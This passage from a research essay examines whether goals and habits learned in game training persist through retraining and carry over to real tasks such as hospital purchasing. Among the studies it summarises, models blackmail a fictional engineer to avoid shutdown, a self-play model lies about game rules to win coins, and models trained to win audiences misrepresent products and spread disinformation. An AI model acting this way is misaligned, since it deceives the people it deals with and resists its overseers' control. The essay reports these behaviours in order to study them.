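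Further training on hospital work might remove any remaining attachment to resources. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple version of this by training agents on one goal and then another. But the hospital training would have to include months when supplies are plentiful. If a purchasing agent trains only on months of shortage, ordering everything available will always be right, just as picking up every key was right in the training mazes, and its developers will find out whether it can stop only once the shelves are full.

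## Do goals learned first survive later training?

Retraining a game-playing agent for hospital work might add a new goal without replacing the old one. The agent could then do well on every task in its new training and still act on its old goal elsewhere.

### From blue diamonds to red crosses

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young of the University of Cambridge, tests this directly, though only in toy mazes. Each maze is an 8×8 grid containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent earns +1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for every other step. There are 12 possible goals, each combining one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring).

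Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 altogether.

For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. This training had not taught the agents to choose between two goals, so they might well have behaved erratically.

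To check whether each agent's choices were consistent, the researchers gave every object a score for that agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players from their results. They split the pairs of objects into four groups and predicted the choices in each group from scores fitted to the other three. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Each agent's choices were therefore consistent enough for a simple list of scores to describe them fairly well.

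The scores show that goals from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. The other two-stage agents showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and partly kept it from learning to value the new one. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses. The first agent presumably had little left to learn, since an agent that heads for red things will find a red cross anyway. The training records fit this explanation. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and recovered quickly, but in some cases they didn't drop, because the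 agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

The order of training mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if crosses came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

Winning a game and meeting a hospital's monthly target might also share a feature, because in both cases the agent earns its reward by reaching a result. If language models learn as the maze agents do, retraining could strengthen the pursuit of targets and leave only a weak concern for the supplies left in the storeroom. This is an analogy, and the maze results can't show that it holds.

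### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also devised a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers (latent variables) and simulates how training would change them.

In the simplest version, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, is

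p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training adjusts the values to increase the objective

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The term h(p) is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest when p is 0.5. The number τ sets how much entropy counts, and so how far the agent falls short of perfect reliability. J is highest when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which makes v about 1.4 and p about 0.8.

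Each stage of training therefore moves the value of its goal object to 1.4. It changes only the features that object has and, in this simplest version, changes them equally. Starting from zero, training gives the following results.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
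| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

For example, training on red diamonds makes red and diamond worth 0.7 each. When training moves to red crosses, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so it needs only another 0.7 to reach 1.4. Red and cross share that increase equally, which leaves red at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have been worth without the first stage.

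The full method lets the network learn some features faster than others. In the fitted version, crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and black 1.6, so training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on its shape. Black may be weak because the maze walls are also black.

To test the method, the researchers trained more agents, some in mazes with a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298. They compared the full method with versions that ignored part of the training history. The errors below measure the gap between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

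| Prediction method | Error across all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions clearly worse, which is good evidence that early training still affected the agents' choices. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the variation.

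In the 108 agents of the main analysis, an old goal that differed from the new one never appeared in the second stage, so valuing it did not hurt the agent's performance. The method also covers cases where the old goal does appear, and there it begins to fade as soon as pursuing it interferes with the new one. Suppose an agent trained on blue diamonds now has to find red crosses in mazes that also contain blue diamonds. At first the agent values the diamond at 1.4 and the cross at 0, so it goes to the diamond about 67% of the time and to the cross about 17%. In the simplest version, for every 5 points that training then adds to red and to cross, it takes 4 points from blue and from diamond.

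If this is right, retraining a purchasing agent with a reward that includes leftover assets should weaken any habit of sacrifice, but only if the retraining tasks give the agent chances to sacrifice assets wastefully.

The toy maze experiment leaves many questions open. Brown and Young used one kind of small image-reading network, one training algorithm and one run per agent. Both stages were the same length, so we don't know whether a much longer second stage would have removed the first goal. Unlike these agents, language models are first trained on huge amounts of text, and they can be told the goal outright in their instructions. Their goals also may not be a neat sum of separate features. Every maze goal was something to reach, and no agent had to give anything up, so the experiment doesn't show whether a habit of sacrifice can persist as a goal can.

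### When the new reward opposes the old habit

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao trained small networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One environment, the "sandbox", resembled a game because it always rewarded completing the task, whatever the network's conduct. The other represented human judgement, and in 60 of its 144 situations it rewarded only good conduct.

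They compared the networks with an idealized learner that keeps a count of what each situation has rewarded. Its probability of breaking the rule is

(1 + t) / (2 + t + c)

where t is the number of times the situation has rewarded the task and c the number of times it has rewarded good conduct. Suppose the learner meets a situation 14 times in the sandbox and then 139 times in the human environment, which always rewards good conduct there. It still breaks the rule with probability 15/155, or about 10%.

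A network that kept retraining on its entire history behaved similarly and also ended up breaking the rule about 10% of the time. But a network that trained only on its newest experience broke it less than 10% of the time after about 30 new experiences, fewer than one per situation. Networks lost good habits just as easily when the human environment came first. Those that had learned the rule without retraining on old experience broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox visits per situation. The same kind of network, when retrained on its full history, broke it only 12% of the time after 21 visits.

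An old habit can therefore disappear quickly when the new reward opposes it and the old training data is gone. Agents have also unlearned selfish play in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard test of cooperation. Developers often keep some old data to preserve a model's skills, and if that data included the games, it might preserve the habits as well. Brennan, Lo and Zhao propose testing both orders of training on a language model but have not yet done so.

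### How much fine-tuning overwrites

Developers mostly fine-tune language models by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers.

Reinforcement learning seems to overwrite much less of what a model has already learned than supervised fine-tuning does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points and left the other tasks practically unchanged. When the model was trained to follow instructions instead, its average on other tasks fell by 27.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 with reinforcement learning. The other tasks included tests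 of ability and two tests of safe behaviour.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain the difference with a small experiment. They trained a network to respond to a picture of a handwritten digit with any even digit if the picture was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so 2 and 8 were both correct answers to a 4. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever correct answer it was already most likely to give, while supervised fine-tuning made it copy an arbitrary one. The further a network's answers moved from where they had started, the more it lost its earlier ability to recognize pictures of clothing. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment and 71% in language models.

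Chen and colleagues found that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. But they too attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training the model on its own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods inside a smaller model and finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind earlier abilities, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

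If habits behave like abilities, reinforcement learning on real tasks would tend to produce an agent close to the game-trained one it started from. A purchasing agent that already spends freely would then probably keep doing so unless spending less brought it a higher reward.

However, values don't always survive later training so well. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) began with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on English questions about animal welfare. Supervised fine-tuning on general helpfulness cut this to 35.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on coding left it at 65.2%, not significantly different from the start. Seawell and colleagues think coding did less damage because it has less in common with the value being tested.

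The model scored lower on compassion after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, both for helpfulness and for coding. On the full set of questions in several languages, reinforcement learning led to scores of 15.4% for helpfulness and 30.3% for coding. Combining the published English and non-English scores gives about 26% and 53% for the supervised versions, and about 44% for the original model. But the models trained by reinforcement learning also scored only about half as well as the supervised ones on a general test of moral reasoning, so some of the drop may reflect worse answers overall rather than a loss of compassion.

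The effect of later training also depends on whether its data favors some values over others. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised the probability that one model would answer neutrally about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. A later stage, in which models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, typically moved such probabilities by only about 0.1. Both answers in a standard pair usually expressed much the same values, so the training gave the model little signal to change its own. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that clearly differed in their values, the same methods could reshape the model's positions.

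A purchasing agent's habits might survive for the same reason. If the answers developers prefer waste as much of the budget as the ones they reject, comparing the two can't teach the agent to waste less.

### Traits that resist removal

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether they could make good behaviour hard to remove in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. That model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit to users.

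The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet gone through this stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each score changed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Test | Without the reinforcement learning | With beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
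| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad behaviour spread much further beyond medicine in the model without the earlier training. Its score on the three broader tests fell by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the other model.

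Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Only one of the two models had been through a long stage of reinforcement learning, 5% of which rewarded good traits. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might make existing behaviour harder to change, even without that 5%.

Prompts allow a fairer comparison. When the researchers told the models to act like a bad medical adviser, the trait-trained model's average score fell by 0.12, while a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning fell by 0.25. The beneficial training itself therefore seems to have added some resistance. But a prompt doesn't change the network's parameters, so this result doesn't show whether that resistance would survive further training.

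If long reinforcement learning entrenches whatever a model already does, rewarding a model for thousands of game victories could entrench indifference to what is left afterwards, just as OpenAI's training entrenched honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that undesirable personas could become locked in. They also found no significant improvement on ten representative tests when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. The choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations, which is a reason to worry about a reward that covers only winning.

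Bad dispositions may not always persist as easily as good ones, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on extra text about AI systems during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and then all given the same later training. A model trained on more text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text. But a model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also ended up below 34%. Early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to find and correct. Other ways of adding such text did cause lasting harm, so it would be risky to assume that later training will remove bad habits a model learned from games.

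## Do habits learned in games reach tasks that are not games?

A habit that survives retraining may still do no harm in real tasks if it appears only in games. People bluff at poker without lying to their suppliers, and a model might separate games from work just as well.

No published study appears to have trained a model on a zero-sum game, retrained it on real tasks, and then tested what it sacrifices. The closest experiments use social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A common version awards points as follows, with the row player's points first.

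| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game isn't zero-sum, because the players' combined score varies from 2 to 6 points. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. Experiments with social dilemmas can therefore show whether agents that learn to disregard other people's losses in a game also do so outside it. They are much less useful for studying whether agents hoard assets or spend them too freely, because no player in these games gives up an asset in order to win.

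### From one dilemma to another

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave some copies a selfish reward based on their own points, and others a moral reward, such as the two players' combined points or a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

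With the points in the table, the combined reward against a cooperator is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A model trained on this reward should therefore always cooperate. The penalty is less strict because it allows the model to defect against a partner who has just defected.

The researchers then tested the models on four other games with two players, two actions and a table of payoffs, and some of the moral strategies carried over. The training also affected the models' answers to prompts that gave no payoffs, but this is weak evidence of a moral disposition. If a prompt doesn't say how each action affects anyone, a model that favours one action may just have learned to prefer its label.

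When Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels for cooperating and defecting, the learned behaviour did not carry over. They acknowledge that the order of the labels may explain part of their results. A model that has learned to pick the first option will seem cooperative in any game that lists cooperation first.

Some models were trained on the selfish reward and then on a moral one. The moral training removed only part of the selfish play, even though both stages used the same game and the new reward directly opposed the old habit. Retraining a game-playing model for hospital work would be a much less direct correction.

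### Claiming all the coins

Ordinary reinforcement learning on social dilemmas tends to make language models greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers disguised by calling the actions A and B. The models at first earned more than greedy players would, then gradually defected more often. In another game, the players divided hats, books and balls, and learned to make the highest possible claim on every item, including items worth more to the other player.

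The third game, Trust-and-Split, shows how wasteful this can be. Two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to the claims.

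If only the player with the winning hand claims the coins, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none. Each player can expect to win half the hands, so both average 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, and the average falls to 27.5. By claiming everything, the player with the losing hand gains 5 points and the other player loses 50. The trained models told each other honestly which hand they held, but still claimed all the coins.

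A purchasing agent with the same habit would insist on a discount worth $5 to the hospital even if it cost the supplier $50. But Piche and colleagues tested their models only in games, so their results don't show whether a purchasing agent would do this.

They also trained a Qwen model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent. When both hands were known, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The Qwen model was not rewarded for lying itself, but lying helped it earn more coins.

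Models can play these games without becoming greedy. When the researchers rewarded each player for the sum of both players' points, the models averaged 49.9 points in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But these generous models averaged 17.5 against greedy ones, which got 50.6.

A method called Advantage Alignment did better at combining cooperation with self-defence. It adds a term to the usual training credit, which multiplies how much better or worse than expected the agent has recently done by how much better or worse than expected the other player does after the agent's latest action. An action that helps the other player therefore earns extra credit if the agent has recently done well, and loses credit if it has done badly. Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with one another and 26.2 against greedy players, though two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

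Models can also carry greedy lessons from one game to the next without any change to their parameters. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a series of social dilemmas. After each game, another model wrote a short strategic lesson from the records, and the researchers put it in the players' next prompt. The last game had ten rounds and let players punish those who contributed too little, so players could benefit from cooperating.

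| Games before the last one | Average payoff in the last game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One short contribution game | 199.0 |
| Three games in random order | 182.0 |
| The same three games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |

The drop after one short game could easily be chance, because results varied widely between groups, but the drop after three games was much larger. One player defected from the first round, explaining that the earlier prisoner's dilemma had shown that mutual defection would dominate. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". The first two games in the ordered series were very short prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting is the rational choice, and the players applied that lesson where it no longer held. However, the later task was also a game, and developers can delete a lesson from a prompt much more easily than from a network's parameters.

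### Conduct outside the games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) warned that agents trained in many environments could pick up immoral tendencies from some of them, such as violent video games. They built a set of 25 text adventures with moral labels for every possible situation, and found that a model with commonsense moral knowledge could steer agents away from harm without hurting their performance. They did not test whether agents carry habits from games into other tasks.

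*Pedagogical Games* describes a language model fine-tuned only on numerical games with several players, using explicit moral rewards but no moral language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments whose subject matter was unrelated to the games.

This is the best evidence so far that a disposition learned in games can affect behaviour elsewhere. But 35% was the largest reduction, and the improvement appeared only when the environment's complexity matched the model's ability and the training used repeated public goods games rather than two-player reciprocity games.

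In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. Suppose four players have 100 points each and the fund doubles. A player who contributes all 100 gets 50 back, and the other three gain 50 each. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody contributes.

Tennant and colleagues found that some strategies carried over from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, to similar games. But *Pedagogical Games* found that training on two-player games brought no such benefit in unrelated environments. A habit can evidently spread to other games without reaching tasks that are not games. Chess, Go and the games in SPIRAL also have two players, so habits learned in them might stay within games too, although these games differ from reciprocity games such as the prisoner's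 dilemma in many other ways.

The effects of training a model to win may not carry over to other tasks as widely as the effects of training it on a moral reward. A model trained to contribute to a shared fund may draw on broadly applicable ideas about fairness that it learned from human writing, while one trained to win might learn a narrower rule about opponents. To find out, researchers would need to train matched copies of a model on moral, selfish and zero-sum rewards and test them all in the same environments.

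### When cooperation depends on a word

Changing a few words in a game's description can change how a model plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave four models several descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and asked them to choose without writing out any reasoning. The point values varied, but defecting was always the better choice for a player who cared only about points. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

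| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral, with actions called Cooperate and Defect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but only about half the time or less when they were called Circle and Square. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, these models cooperated 0% to 39% of the time. The smallest model did the opposite of the larger ones when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, apparently because it recognized the game and had a fixed response to it.

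Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the smallest model's layers, the stages through which a network processes its input. The model's internal signals pointed towards defecting for about the first three quarters of the layers, then shifted sharply towards cooperating, and the last layer partly reversed this shift. The late shift towards cooperating appeared only when the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

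How much models cooperate also depends on the type of dilemma. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, possibly because a public goods game allows partial contributions while the prisoner's dilemma offers only two choices. The prisoner's dilemma also requires the prompt to spell out every action and outcome.

To test whether habits learned in games carry over to a task such as purchasing, evaluators need to word the task in several ways and also test a copy of the model without the game training. If a game-trained model plays selfishly but treats suppliers well, its selfish habit may depend on wording that appears in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a purchase order. If it treats suppliers badly, it might have done so even without the game training.

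### Selfishness from reasoning alone

Reasoning for longer can also make a model less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with ones designed to reason at length before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model, and the table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
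|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation collapsed in the OpenAI and Google models but hardly changed in Claude, while DeepSeek-V3 was already uncooperative. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-4o cooperated too much to maximize its own payoff, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its own. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models often defected in a public goods game, while other models mostly cooperated.

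Reasoning models are trained differently from ordinary ones, so these comparisons alone can't show that reasoning causes the selfishness. But Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps, with no further training. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with fifteen. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". So the model may have steered itself towards a selfish answer rather than reached one by careful thought.

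In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four players using o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by relying on the partners' contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

This complicates any test of SPIRAL or GameSmith, which use games to teach models to reason. If such a model became less generous, the cause might be the extra reasoning rather than winning. GameSmith's comparison models, which learned from written reasoning about mathematics and logic, would be a suitable control, because if they became equally selfish, the games would not be the cause.

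Evaluators also can't use a different model as the baseline. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across a series of small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A developer who compared a new game-trained model with last year's model could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the games.

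Models that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma didn't make smaller demands in bargaining games, so a hospital can't use that cooperation to predict how hard an agent will press its suppliers. Affonso also found large differences between models in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than half the time through the ninth round, but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round.

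Goodwill has no further use in the tenth and last round, just as a spare rook has none once checkmate is certain. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is close to the habit of sacrifice that would be worrying in a hospital, but Affonso's results don't show where it came from. It could also have come from the large amount of game theory in models' training text, where the standard advice is to defect in the last round.

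A fair test would use three copies of one model. Researchers would train one on zero-sum games and another on a similar amount of mathematical reasoning, and leave the third as it was. All three would then receive the same hospital training. The researchers would vary the wording of the tasks, the time left and the stated value of leftover assets. If only the game-trained copy gave up goodwill it had been told was valuable, the games would be the likely cause.

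### Copying an action or learning a reason

Research on safety training offers some evidence about when training carries over to new situations. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

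Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test cut misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%. But training so close to the test did little to improve the models' behaviour in a broader audit.

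In another set of examples, the AI advised people who faced their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples achieved about the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best overall in the broader audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misalignment rate was 19% rather than about 1%.

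In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. In further experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour and so didn't work against them.

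Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing it the behaviour alone. If the same is true of games, a model that only copies chess moves should carry few habits over to a task like running a storeroom. Self-play in which the model reasons in words is more worrying, because it also reinforces the reasoning that comes before a winning move. A model that keeps writing that the other side's loss is its own gain might learn this as a general principle. Nobody has shown that this happens. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic's researchers chose their explanations carefully, whereas self-play rewards any reasoning that comes before a win.

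Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and it didn't carry over well to tasks in which the model used tools. The researchers think that in those tasks the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. A habit learned in text-based games might not carry over to a purchasing agent's work for the same reason. But training meant to correct that habit might not carry over either if it consisted only of conversations.

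Adding tool descriptions to the safety training helped somewhat, even though the model never needed to use the tools. Varied training therefore seems to help good conduct carry over to other tasks. GameSmith's hundreds of game variants might likewise help a habit of playing to win carry over.

### Whether a bluff stays in the game

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who try to eliminate the villagers, and the villagers discuss and vote on whom to remove. A werewolf must usually lie to win. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained first on expert players' games and explanations, then on its own good and bad decisions in games against various other models. It won an average of 61% of its games against a range of models, and 12 of 20 against experienced human players.

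The researchers acknowledge that language models could learn sophisticated deception this way, but they compare it to bluffing in poker and call such behaviours "fundamentally different from real-world deception". They also say developers should make sure these abilities stay within games.

Lying to a supplier who asks about next month's order is morally different from lying in Werewolf, because everyone who plays Werewolf has agreed that the werewolves may lie and the supplier hasn't agreed to be lied to. But the model would treat the two situations differently only if it had learned that permission to lie ends with the game.

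Ye and colleagues didn't test whether their model's habits carried over to tasks that are not games. They showed that it could still win a version of Werewolf in which a new role, the Hunter, replaced one of the old ones. SPIRAL likewise used its game of Truth and Deception to measure whether a model could win, and the Qwen model lied about rock and scissors in the game that had rewarded it for getting more coins. Other researchers have found more deception in models trained to compete for customers and votes, but they trained those models on realistic tasks rather than games.

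A fairly simple direct test would give the Werewolf model and a copy without the game training the same correspondence with a supplier, in which a false claim about a rival's price would secure a discount. Researchers could then add an instruction to be honest, or describe the negotiation as a game. If the trained model lied more often than the copy only when the negotiation was called a game, that would support the claim that bluffing stays within games. If it also lied more often in plain correspondence, that would suggest the habit had carried over to a real task.

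## What training on realistic tasks does by itself

A model might learn to mislead suppliers from business tasks alone, without any training on games. If this is common, bad conduct in a game-trained agent is only weak evidence that the games caused it. Instrumental convergence is one reason to expect such learning. Several recent experiments test the idea by rewarding models for selling products, pleasing users or finding answers.

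### Contests for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, a Qwen and a Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each picked the message they preferred. Training made the model more likely to produce the message most of them picked, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

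Each contest is zero-sum for the two competitors, because a pitch can gain a customer only by taking one from its rival. If 12 of 20 customers choose one pitch, the other gets 8. The customers' interests don't affect the reward. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A customer who buys the case for that reason may lose out, but the choice still counts in the pitch's favor.

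So although the subject matter is realistic, the reward works much like one in a two-player game. The training also resembles self-play, because the same model writes both messages. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn bad conduct without playing chess or poker, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn it without competition.

The training made both models somewhat better at winning. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. The Qwen model with text feedback won 50.5% of the time in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. The Llama model won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

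GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages containing each kind before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
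| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's headline result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen only, and reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%, even as it won more contests.

The headline 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different versions of Llama's training. The version that produced the sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

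El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by traits such as age, education and income rather than by biographies. The models still learned to win, mostly by larger margins than before. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. How much harm a model learns from competing evidently depends on what its audience likes.

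The researchers tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, but only in the three tasks the models were trained on, so the results don't show whether a model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches would also mislead a supplier. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from further training on persuasive writing rather than from rewarding the winning message. Comparing the trained models with a copy trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair would show how much comes from rewarding the winner.

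### Rewards for pleasing a user

Giving advice is a cleaner test than selling because an adviser has no rival to beat. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used reinforcement learning to train 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users.

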